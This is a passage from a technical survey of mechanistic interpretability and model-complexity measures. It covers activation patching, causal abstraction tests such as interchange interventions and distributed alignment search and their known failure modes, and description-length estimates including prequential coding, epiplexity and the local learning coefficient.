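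The choice of metric can also change how components rank by effect. Suppose the log-odds of the correct answer are 4 on each of two prompts. One component lowers them by 2 on both prompts, and another lowers them by 3.5 on only one. The first component has the larger average effect on the log-odds (2 against 1.75), but the second has the larger average effect on the probability (0.18 against 0.10). The metric also affects the error of attribution patching. In the logistic example, the log-odds are the activation itself, so measuring them instead of the probability would make the first-order estimate exact.

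Averaging over prompts can also hide components. Kramár and colleagues saw some that responded only to a particular name, so their average effect is small even if their effect is large when that name appears.

### Why isolated effects do not add up

Researchers often choose a circuit by measuring the effect of each component separately, but these effects do not add up to the effect of the whole circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of patching several components together equals the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every group of two or more. The published IOI circuit has 26 heads, which gives about 67 million interaction terms.

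Some of these interactions are large. GPT-2 has "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads that take over when the name movers stop working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that disabling eleven name movers and backups together lowered the IOI metric by 1.30, from an original value of 2.57. The effects of disabling each head alone add up to only 0.67, because disabling a backup has little effect while the name movers still work. For a random set of eleven heads, the individual effects added up to roughly the joint effect.

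Interactions can also work in the other direction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads lowered the metric by 3.68, less than patching only the 26 heads in the circuit did. Researchers therefore need a separate test of whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own.

Patching one component at a time may not reveal an interaction. Suppose head A feeds into head B. Patching A changes B only to the value the network computes from the patched A, and patching B leaves A unchanged, so the researcher never sees a changed A together with any other value of B. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much this method cannot determine when the connections are linear and the metric is a cubic polynomial of the activations. A cubic in two activations has ten coefficients,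 and patching one activation at a time can determine only seven independent combinations of them. With five activations, there are 56 coefficients and it can determine only 16 independent combinations.

Kadu and colleagues' remedy is to change A and then measure B's effect again. They tried this on one connection in the IOI circuit, from a head that suppresses the repeated name to a name mover. When they changed the earlier head, the name mover's effect shifted by 2.62% of its usual size in the median run, and the changes were also small when they repeated the test on 24 new prompts. For this pair, the effect measured in isolation is still a good estimate after the earlier head changes. They treat the result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

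Tracr compiles programs into transformers, so researchers know in advance how the resulting networks work. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 such networks and found that in 99 of them, the interaction between a component and the rest of the network was practically zero for every component and input tested. A method that ignores these interactions could therefore pass known-answer tests on most of these networks and still rank attention heads misleadingly in a trained language model.

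## Causal abstraction: testing whether a network runs a proposed algorithm

Activation patching can show that a component matters for an answer, but not what it computes. Causal abstraction tests a guess about that computation. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, pairs its variables with parts of the network, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the paired part of the network. If the effects match for every possible change, the network implements the algorithm in a precise sense. Nobody can try every change to a large network or every way of pairing it with an algorithm, so researchers report how often the effects match in a sample of changes, under the best pairing they have found.

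### Matching an algorithm to a network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input is four numbers, each 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm computes two intermediate variables, B1 and B2. B1 is 1 if the first two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ, and B2 does the same for the last two. The answer C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal and 0 otherwise.

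The network has two hidden layers of four neurons each. In the first layer, neurons 1 and 2 compute max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), so both are 0 when the first pair is equal, and one of them is 1 when it is not. Neurons 3 and 4 do the same for the second pair. If a is the sum of neurons 1 and 2, and b the sum of neurons 3 and 4, the rest of the network computes

y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

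This is 0.01 when exactly one pair is equal and 0 otherwise.

Saying that the network implements the algorithm requires two maps. The state map τ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Here B1 is 1 if neurons 1 and 2 have the same value, B2 is 1 if neurons 3 and 4 do, and C is 1 if y is 0. The intervention map ω translates each intervention on the network into one on the algorithm, so "set neurons 1 and 2 to 0" becomes "set B1 to 1". The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

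τ(network run under i) = algorithm run under ω(i)

When each variable also has its own separate group of neurons, as in this example, researchers speak of a constructive abstraction.

This is a much stronger condition than giving the right answers. A table of the answers to all 16 possible inputs would also make no mistakes, but no part of it would correspond to B1.

### Swapping values between inputs

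The standard test is the interchange intervention, which is activation patching with the algorithm used to predict the result. The researcher runs the network on a source input, records the activations of the neurons paired with one of the algorithm's variables, and patches them into a run on a base input. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

In one example, the base is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source is (0, 1, 0, 0). Only the first pair in the base is equal, so the answer is 0. The first pair in the source differs, so moving B1 from source to base sets B1 to 0. B1 and B2 are then equal, and the algorithm's answer becomes 1. In the network, the same swap changes neurons 1 and 2 from (0, 0) to (0, 1), which makes a and b both 1 and y equal to 0. Since y = 0 also means an answer of 1, the swap passes.

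Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that pass. The small network has 16 × 16 = 256 possible swaps for B1, and all of them pass.

A wrong pairing can also score well. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that computes "p and q" with two hidden neurons. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries a mixture of p and q. If a researcher pairs the first neuron with p and copies its value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), the algorithm's answer becomes "true". The network's final sum is −0.26, and it must be above 0 for "true", so the swap fails. The other 15 swaps for p succeed, giving an IIA of 94%. A network that always answered "false" would score 75% on the same swaps, so an IIA is hard to interpret without a baseline.

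### Distributed alignment search

The failure disappears if the researcher rotates the two activations back by 20 degrees before swapping, because each rotated coordinate then carries exactly one input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such rotations automatically. It works as follows:

1. The researcher picks a layer, and in a language model also a token position, and decides how many dimensions each variable gets. The remaining dimensions hold activity that the algorithm does not describe.
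2. They run the network on a base and a source input and multiply both activation vectors by the same rotation matrix.
3. They copy the variable's dimensions from the rotated source vector into the rotated base vector.
4. They rotate the result back and let the later layers finish.
5. They compare the output with the algorithm's answer and use gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that this answer becomes more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.

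After many such steps, the researcher measures the IIA on new pairs of inputs. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a version called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form, in which any learnable, invertible function can replace the rotation.

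DAS reached an IIA of 100% on a network trained on a version of the equality task, and on a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. In the language model, the variable was whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". However, Geiger and colleagues found that they could split the aligned subspace into separate representations of the two words, so the model was apparently still storing the words and had not yet computed the relation between them. They found no such split in the equality network. A perfect IIA therefore does not establish whether a subspace represents a relation or the separate items being related.

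### What the score leaves out

The IIA that researchers report is a proxy for full agreement under all interventions, and it falls short for three separate reasons.

One source of error is that researchers test only a random sample of base and source pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so 20,000 prompts give 400 million pairs. The sampling error is random, and ordinary confidence limits cover it as long as the inputs of interest resemble the ones sampled.

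Swaps also reach only some of the network's possible states. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines interchange abstraction as agreement under all swaps between real inputs. It is weaker than constructive abstraction because it covers only the internal states that inputs can produce. In the small equality network, neurons 1 and 2 are only ever (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). If a researcher sets both to 1 by hand while the second pair is equal, the state map translates them as "equal" because they match, and the algorithm's answer is 1. But a is now 2 and b is 0, so y is 0.02 and the network's answer is 0. Redefining "equal" as "both zero" fixes this case, but the network and the algorithm still disagree if neuron 1 is set to 200 while the second pair differs.

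Geiger, Harding and Icard exclude such states from their definition. The exclusion is reasonable for explaining how a network handles ordinary inputs, but it matters more to someone who plans to steer a model by pushing its activations to unusual values, because a perfect IIA gives no assurance about the model's behavior in those states. No number of successful swaps can establish a constructive abstraction under a given pairing, though a single failed swap refutes it.

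The last reason is that researchers try only some alignment maps, the functions that pair activations with variables. DAS is usually limited to rotations of one layer, and gradient descent can miss the best one. Apart from sampling error, the IIA it finds is a lower bound on the best IIA that any map could reach. A low score may mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the search was too narrow. Trying more maps makes the test easier to pass, so a wider search is not the right response here. It would be for the first two problems, because more samples and more kinds of intervention make the test stricter.

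### When every network passes

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how far this can go. Their theorem allows any invertible map from a layer's activations to a new set of coordinates, however complicated. It rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
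- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it if the only test is swaps between real inputs.

Roughly, this is possible because the map can work as a lookup table. The activations identify the input, so the map can look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have on that input and store it in a reserved coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map can send the altered coordinates to an activation that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. The map then carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only has to have different activations for different inputs and be able to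 produce every output.

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues dropped the assumption that the network solves the task. They replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network and tested language models from the Pythia family on IOI, the task with the sentence about Mary and John. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Untrained, randomly initialised models reached an IIA of 100% at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The researchers could also align the algorithm, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. On the equality task, a randomly initialised network reached an IIA of more than 80%.

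They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | High for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every step, including before training |

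As the model learned the task, simpler and simpler maps were enough, so the tests could detect a change from training. The complexity of the simplest map that works therefore seems more informative than the score of a powerful map.

Widening the search raises the score because a larger family of maps contains the smaller one, so its best member fits the data at least as well. But a pass is evidence for an algorithm only to the extent that networks running something else would fail. With the eight-layer map, the trained and untrained models both score about 100%, so the score does not distinguish them. If there is no limit on the map, the theorem fixes the best possible IIA at 100%, and a measured IIA is just a lower bound on that known value. The score is therefore informative only if the search is limited, even though that limit looked like a defect of the proxy.

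Findings about where a network computes something depend just as much on the type of map used. When Sutter and colleagues used rotations on the trained equality network, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, as if the two equalities were no longer available there. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers.

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find the map. One algorithm the researchers tested on the equality network copies the first input into a variable and computes the answer from there. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every map they tried, including the non-linear ones. They suspect that their reversible network was too small, since the first input seemed to be recoverable from the activations.

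### Restricting the map or testing it on new cases

The most common reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This is justified if networks store variables in linear subspaces, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Many methods rely on it, but researchers have reported several cases where networks encode variables in other ways, for example in recurrent networks that store sequences. Researchers who allow only rotations will miss those variables. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity where there is no good reason to expect linearity. They admit there is no principled way to strike that balance. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read a variable off a network's activations, and never settled it.

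Another reply is that a lookup table should fail on cases it has not seen. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. This check is useful only if the test set changes something that the map could have memorised. The researchers had also measured the 100% scores on held-out pairs, but those pairs evidently did not differ enough from the training pairs to expose the problem.

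A simple precaution is to repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores nearly as well, the score probably comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned.

### Passing through unused pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that even a rotation can pass the test for the wrong reason, because swapping a subspace can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway that the model does not normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion.

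Suppose a network takes a number x and returns it. It has three neurons, with values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron doesn't affect the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input. A researcher swaps the component along the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2. With a base of 3 and a source of 7, this adds 2 to each of those neurons and changes the state from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3). The output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, as if the researcher had swapped x itself. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%, even though the swap never changes neuron 3, which normally carries the number to the output.

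Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using directions with no normal effect on the output is not inherently a problem, and that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace. Whether they count as errors also depends on the definition of causality. Both sides are partly right about the example. The direction carries the right number and can set the output, so it would be useful for steering the network. But the network doesn't normally use it to produce its answer, so it would mislead anyone who wanted to monitor how the network does that. Holding neuron 2 at its usual value of 0 during the swap would distinguish the direction's ability to set the output from its role in normal computation, because the output would go back to 3. In a large model, though, researchers rarely know in advance which directions are dormant.

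Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a related problem that involves no dormant direction. In their example, a language model writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a neuron that is −1 when the subject is a man and +1 when it is a woman, but connects it to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. A map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Suppose the value along the verb direction is −0.5 for singular subjects, and positive values produce "are". Swapping the combined direction from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" adds 1 to both parts. The verb value rises to 0.5 and the model writes "are", as if it chose verbs by gender.

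A swap between two sentences about women would change nothing, and the model would still write "is". A test that includes such swaps would therefore catch this toy version. Real cases may be harder to catch. DAS found such parasite features in pretrained models on two tasks, syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. *Parasite Features* concludes that agreement under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

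### Several explanations for one network

If many explanations pass the same tests, the tests cannot identify the right one. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. When they instead started from candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where these fit, they found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1.

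Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example where this happens even with an exact match. A second algorithm for the equality task computes D1, which is 1 if the first pair is equal, and D2, which is the final answer worked out directly from all four inputs. It outputs D2 and never uses D1, whereas the original algorithm uses the equality of the first pair to help determine the answer. But each algorithm is a relabelling of the other, because B1 equals D1, and B2 is 1 exactly when D1 and D2 are equal. Changing D1 alone corresponds to flipping both B1 and B2, which leaves the answer unchanged. A researcher who accepts any invertible map can therefore fit both algorithms to the same network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions does not determine where the network represents each variable. Determining this requires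 a further condition, such as a separate group of neurons for each variable.

Circuits have a similar problem. "Interpretability in the Wild" identified the IOI circuit in GPT-2 and judged it by three criteria, which others have since adopted. Let F(C) be the performance of a circuit C when everything outside it is disabled, and let M be the whole model.

- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Completeness: F(C) and F(M) stay close when the researcher removes the same set of components from both, whichever part of the circuit that set is.
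- Minimality: for every component in the circuit, there is some set of other components such that, once they are gone, removing this one changes the performance a lot.

The IOI circuit has too many subsets of heads to test its completeness on every one. "Interpretability in the Wild" instead tests random subsets, groups of heads with similar roles, and subsets that a greedy search picked out as likely to fail.

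In a post on the LessWrong forum, Niels and Iván show that the criteria can fail even when someone checks every subset. In their example, component A does the task alone. A second component always outputs −1, a third always outputs +1, and the model adds up all three outputs. The constants cancel, but removing just one of them makes the answer wrong.

| Circuit | Performance | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
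|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1 and +1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and −1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A alone meets all the criteria, but so does the full set of three components, two of which are useless. The circuit in the middle row is also odd, because removing a component makes it complete. The results also depend on how finely the researcher divides the network. If the two constants count as one component, removing it makes no difference, and the three-part circuit is no longer minimal.

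Niels and Iván suggest applying the minimality test to groups of components instead of single ones. This would catch their example, but a large circuit has too many groups to test them all.

### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

Most real IIA scores fall between chance and perfect. A score of 78% could mean that an algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is exactly right on some inputs and useless on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to distinguish these cases. They keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly and find an alignment with DAS or a similar method. They then build a graph of the inputs, joining two inputs if swaps between them pass in both directions. The abstraction holds exactly on any group of inputs that are all joined to one another. Finding the largest such group is the clique problem,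 which is NP-hard, so they use a greedy search and accept groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

They first tried this on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each variable is true half the time. DAS aligned the final answer to an early position in the model with an IIA of about 78%. The graph split into two groups, one where "o1 and o2" was false and one where it was true. In the first group the answer is o3, so a subspace that carried only o3 would pass every swap there. If the three variables are independent, such a subspace would score 81% over all inputs, close to what DAS found. So DAS found a fairly high IIA for the final answer at a position where the model had probably computed only part of it.

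Repeating the procedure on "o1 and o2" recovered the rest of the algorithm and ruled out the logically equivalent formula "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)", which no test of the model's answers could have done. Limiting the maps and testing the intermediate steps therefore makes non-identifiability less severe.

The other two tests used pretrained models. In one, Gemma-2-2B read a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were joined. The hypothesis held when the question was about one of the first three statements or the last, and mostly failed for those in between. On new inputs, a rule based on these four positions picked out a set with an IIA of 90%, and a classifier that used the model's internal features reached 98%.

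In the other test, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city, separately from its country or continent. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within the groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. This is weaker evidence than the 98% in the list task, where the group contained four different positions, so the swaps had to change the model's answer to pass. Among English-speaking cities, the correct answer is still English after any swap, so a subspace with no effect on the model would also pass. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

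## Description length and model complexity

Sutter and colleagues recommend weighing an alignment map's accuracy against its complexity. Doing this for any explanation requires a way to measure complexity. Counting weights is not enough, because a network with a billion weights may have memorised its training data or learned a simple rule. The most common alternative is description length, the number of bits it takes to write something down. The ideal measure is the length of the shortest possible description, but no algorithm can compute it.

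Safety researchers have practical reasons to want such a number. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) want to tell whether fine-tuning taught a model a new ability or brought out one it already had. A hidden ability is harder to guard against because someone with little data and computing power might be able to bring it out. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) suggest that knowing how far a capability can be compressed could help developers decide how to protect a model's weights from theft.

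### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a program can begin with an interpreter for the other language. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity. Most strings have a complexity close to their length, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by 10 bits or more.

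No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, another program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. This second program would need far fewer than a million bits, so the string it prints would have a complexity below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

Upper bounds on K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, are easy to find, since any program that prints x is at least that long. For any real compression method, the length of the compressed x plus the length of the decompressor is therefore an upper bound. Running all shorter programs in parallel would eventually lower the bound to K(x). But some of those programs never stop, and there is no general way to tell which, so nobody would know when the search had finished.

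Most lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity are impossible to prove. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that every formal proof system has a constant L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above L. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) states that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models store terabytes.

A compressor's upper bound on description length can be far above the true minimum. Suppose a cryptographic random number generator turns a 256-bit seed into a gigabyte of output. A program of a few thousand bits can print this output, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient compressor that lacks the seed can noticeably shorten the eight billion bits. The compressor's bound is then more than a million times too high.

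### Three ways to encode labels

Any model that assigns probabilities also defines a code, in which an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A two-part code describes a model H and then uses it to encode the data x, for a total of

L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)

where L(H) is the length of the model's description. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest total. For neural networks, the first part is the problem. CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so sending the labels without any model takes about 166,000 bits. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each would take 16 million.

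A prequential code transmits the labels without sending the network's weights. The sender and receiver both start with the images and the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first label using the network's prediction, and then both train their copies on that label. They repeat this for each later label. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and the same trained network as the sender.

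Laplace's rule is a simple model that one can use in this way. After s ones among n labels, it gives the next label a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. For the labels 1, 1, 1, 1, the probabilities multiply to

1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · 4/5 = 1/5

which takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In hindsight, the best model is "always 1", under which the labels take no bits at all. The excess over the best model in hindsight is the regret, so here all 2.32 bits are regret.

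A variational code sends a probability distribution over weights instead of exact values. Its length is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this distribution from one agreed in advance, plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data using weights drawn from the distribution sent. The code therefore uses no bits on precision that doesn't affect the predictions. For the labels 1, 1, 1, 1, suppose the parties agree in advance on a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 for the probability of a 1. Narrowing it to a uniform distribution from 0.6 to 1 takes 1.32 bits, and the labels then take 1.35 bits on average, for a total of 2.67. The table compares the lengths of the codes in bits.

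| Code | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 4 | 4 |
| Two-part, choosing among probabilities of 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 | 2.32 | 6.32 |
| Prequential, with Laplace's rule | 2.32 | 4.91 |
| Variational, with the best single range | 2.67 | 5.08 |

The variational code is longer here only because it has to use a flat range. If it could use a distribution of any shape, it would match Laplace's rule exactly. Variational codes for networks are similarly limited because they usually treat each weight as independent of the others. When Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier compared the codes on image classifiers in 2018, the variational codes compressed the labels surprisingly badly, while prequential codes were much shorter. Both lengths are valid upper bounds, but someone with only the variational result would have concluded that deep networks are poor compressors.

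### Subtracting one code length from another

A prequential code transmits the labels and the trained network together, and researchers often want to know how much of the code's length is due to the network. They usually take the total length and subtract the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the final network. On a plot of the loss during training, this difference is the area between the curve and its final level.

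Finzi and colleagues use it to estimate epiplexity, their measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they take the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the average cost of the data X. The epiplexity is the length of this best program, and the cost of the data under it is the time-bounded entropy.

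They illustrate the difference with three cellular automata, which are simple rules for updating a row of cells. They trained language models to predict the result of applying each rule 48 times to a row of 64 cells. A short program can compute the result for any of the rules, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the results, given the starting rows, is tiny in all three cases. With rule 15, the model learned quickly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. With rule 30, it made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was high and there was almost no epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

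Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the prequential estimate is not a bound. It is the difference between two code lengths, each an upper bound, so it can be too high or too low. Suppose the shortest description of the data and network together is 100 bits, and that of the data given the network is 70, which leaves 30 for the network. If the real codes take 110 and 105 bits, the estimate is 5, which is too low. If they take 110 and 71, it is 39, which is too high. A guaranteed upper bound would require a lower bound on the quantity being subtracted, and Chaitin's theorem largely rules that out. The argument also shows that a program of roughly the estimated length exists, but not that it runs within the time limit.

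Finzi and colleagues' more rigorous alternative, requential coding, trains a student network on tokens sampled from a teacher network. The sender and receiver both have the student, so the code length for each token is roughly the divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions. These add up to the length of a real code for the student, with a known running time. Requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long as the prequential method. The prequential estimates were typically several times larger than the requential ones, but the two correlated well, particularly among similar datasets. They caution that this correlation is not guaranteed elsewhere.

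Even the requential length does not bound the epiplexity, because the network that the search finds may not be the best program. If the best program takes 30 bits and encodes the data in another 70, the total is 100 bits. A search might instead find a 10-bit program that encodes the data in 95 bits. Its total of 105 bits is a valid upper bound on the minimum total of 100, but its length of 10 bits is below the true epiplexity of 30.

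The result also depends on which loss researchers subtract from the prequential code length. Suppose a network memorises random labels for the CIFAR-10 images. Earlier labels do not help to predict later ones, so the prequential code takes about 166,000 bits. The final network fits its training labels perfectly, so subtracting its training loss leaves all 166,000 bits, a figure that includes everything the network has stored. Donoway and colleagues instead subtract the final network's loss on the same number of new examples, and call the difference excess description length. It includes only what helps with new examples. Encoding new random labels takes at least 166,000 bits on average, so the excess description length here is about zero, or negative if the network has become overconfident.

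For some purposes, the estimated length itself has to be accurate. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses prequential coding to predict when a network will stop relying on a simple but unreliable cue, such as the background of a photograph. It assumes the network behaves like the best two-part code. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05. The better rule gives a shorter total after 900/0.45 = 2,000 examples. If the estimates of both rules' lengths were three times too high, the predicted switch would come at 6,000 examples, even though the estimates ranked the rules correctly.

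In tests on coloured handwritten digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched between cues in the order their theory predicted. The theory also predicts that more data can make a model less reliable, because with enough data it becomes worthwhile to learn complicated cues that work only in the training environments.

### What prequential regret bounds

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove a theorem that connects regret to a definite description length. They measure regret against the final trained network rather than the best possible one, which gives a different value. For example, after four labels that are all 1, Laplace's rule gives the next label a 5/6 probability of being 1. Encoding the four labels with that final prediction takes 1.05 bits, so the regret is 1.27 bits, compared with 2.32 bits when measured against the best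 possible predictor.

Suppose training is deterministic, so the inputs X and labels Y fully determine the trained weights θ. Let T(θ | X) be the probability of getting θ if one drew new labels for the same inputs and retrained. The description length in the theorem is −log T(θ | X), the length of θ in a code built around the training procedure. Nobody can use this code in practice, because finding T would require far too many training runs.

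The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. If P(Y | X) is the true probability of the labels and T(Y | X, θ) is their probability given that training produced θ, then

−log T(θ | X) = −log P(Y | X) + log T(Y | X, θ)

The theorem assumes that the network gives its own training labels a probability of at least T(Y | X, θ). The last term is then at most the negative of the network's training loss. On average, no code for the labels, including the prequential code, can be shorter than −log P(Y | X). Together, these bounds imply that the average regret is at least the average description length of the weights.

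Yang and colleagues note that nobody can check the assumption directly. It is also stricter than it looks. For given inputs and weights, the network's probabilities and the probabilities T(Y | X, θ) each add up to 1 over all possible sets of labels, so one can be larger for some sets only if it is smaller for others. If the assumption holds for every set of labels that leads to θ, the two distributions must be identical, which seems very unlikely for a real network.

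A weaker result holds without the assumption. Deterministic training cannot put more information into the weights than the labels contain, and the prequential code takes at least that many bits on average. The average regret can therefore fall below the average description length by at most the average final training loss, summed over all examples. This loss is close to zero for an image classifier that fits nearly all its training labels, but language models usually finish training with a substantial loss, so the result is much less useful for them.

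Yang and colleagues also tested whether regret predicts how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, regret's correlation with this gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification errors. An estimate of the information the weights hold about the training set had correlations of only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for errors. For 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, regret's correlations were again 0.9 or higher.

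Some of this correlation follows from how regret and the gap in loss are defined. A prequential code evaluates every label before the network trains on it, so its length is the sum of the network's losses on unseen data. Regret is this sum minus the final training loss, and the gap is the final loss on unseen data minus the final training loss. The two would probably correlate even if regret were unrelated to the length of the weights. The correlations are therefore good evidence that regret predicts the gap, but only weak evidence that it measures description length.

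Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on any description length. They had learned so little that their training accuracy was below 25%.

### The local learning coefficient

Another approach is to ask how precisely one has to specify the weights. If many nearby settings work almost as well, a rough description is enough. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

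V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. The whole number m, the multiplicity, has a smaller effect.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The loss is at most ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, a range of width 2ε^(1/2), so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. When ε is 0.0001, the range is 0.02 wide for w² and 0.2 wide for w⁴.

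The Hessian does not fully capture this difference. At the minimum, the second derivatives of w⁴, w⁶ and a completely flat loss are all zero, although their learning coefficients are 1/4, 1/6 and 0. If the loss of a model with d weights curves upwards in every direction, as w² does, λ is d/2. In neural networks, the loss around a minimum is flatter than that in many directions. Such minima are called degenerate, and their λ is below d/2.

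Urdshals and colleagues prove that, for n data points, a certain two-part code is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n bits longer than a code based on the true distribution, up to a constant. This is because n data points justify specifying the weights only to a tolerance of about 1/n, which takes roughly −log V(1/n) bits. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the model can represent the true distribution exactly.

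Laplace's rule shows the same growth. For a fair coin, the loss is quadratic around the correct probability, so λ is 1/2. If exactly half of the tosses are heads, the rule's regret is 4.66 bits after a thousand tosses and 9.64 bits after a million. The increase of 4.98 bits is half of log₂ 1,000.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

The only known general method for finding λ exactly is an algebraic procedure called resolution of singularities, which is intractable for most networks. Researchers instead start at the trained weights w₀ and sample nearby weights w with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where L is the average loss on n examples and β controls how far the samples spread. The estimate is

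λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w₀)

For a loss of w², the average loss of the samples is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4. Sumio Watanabe proved in 2013 that the estimator's bias disappears as n grows if β is proportional to 1/log n and certain technical conditions hold.

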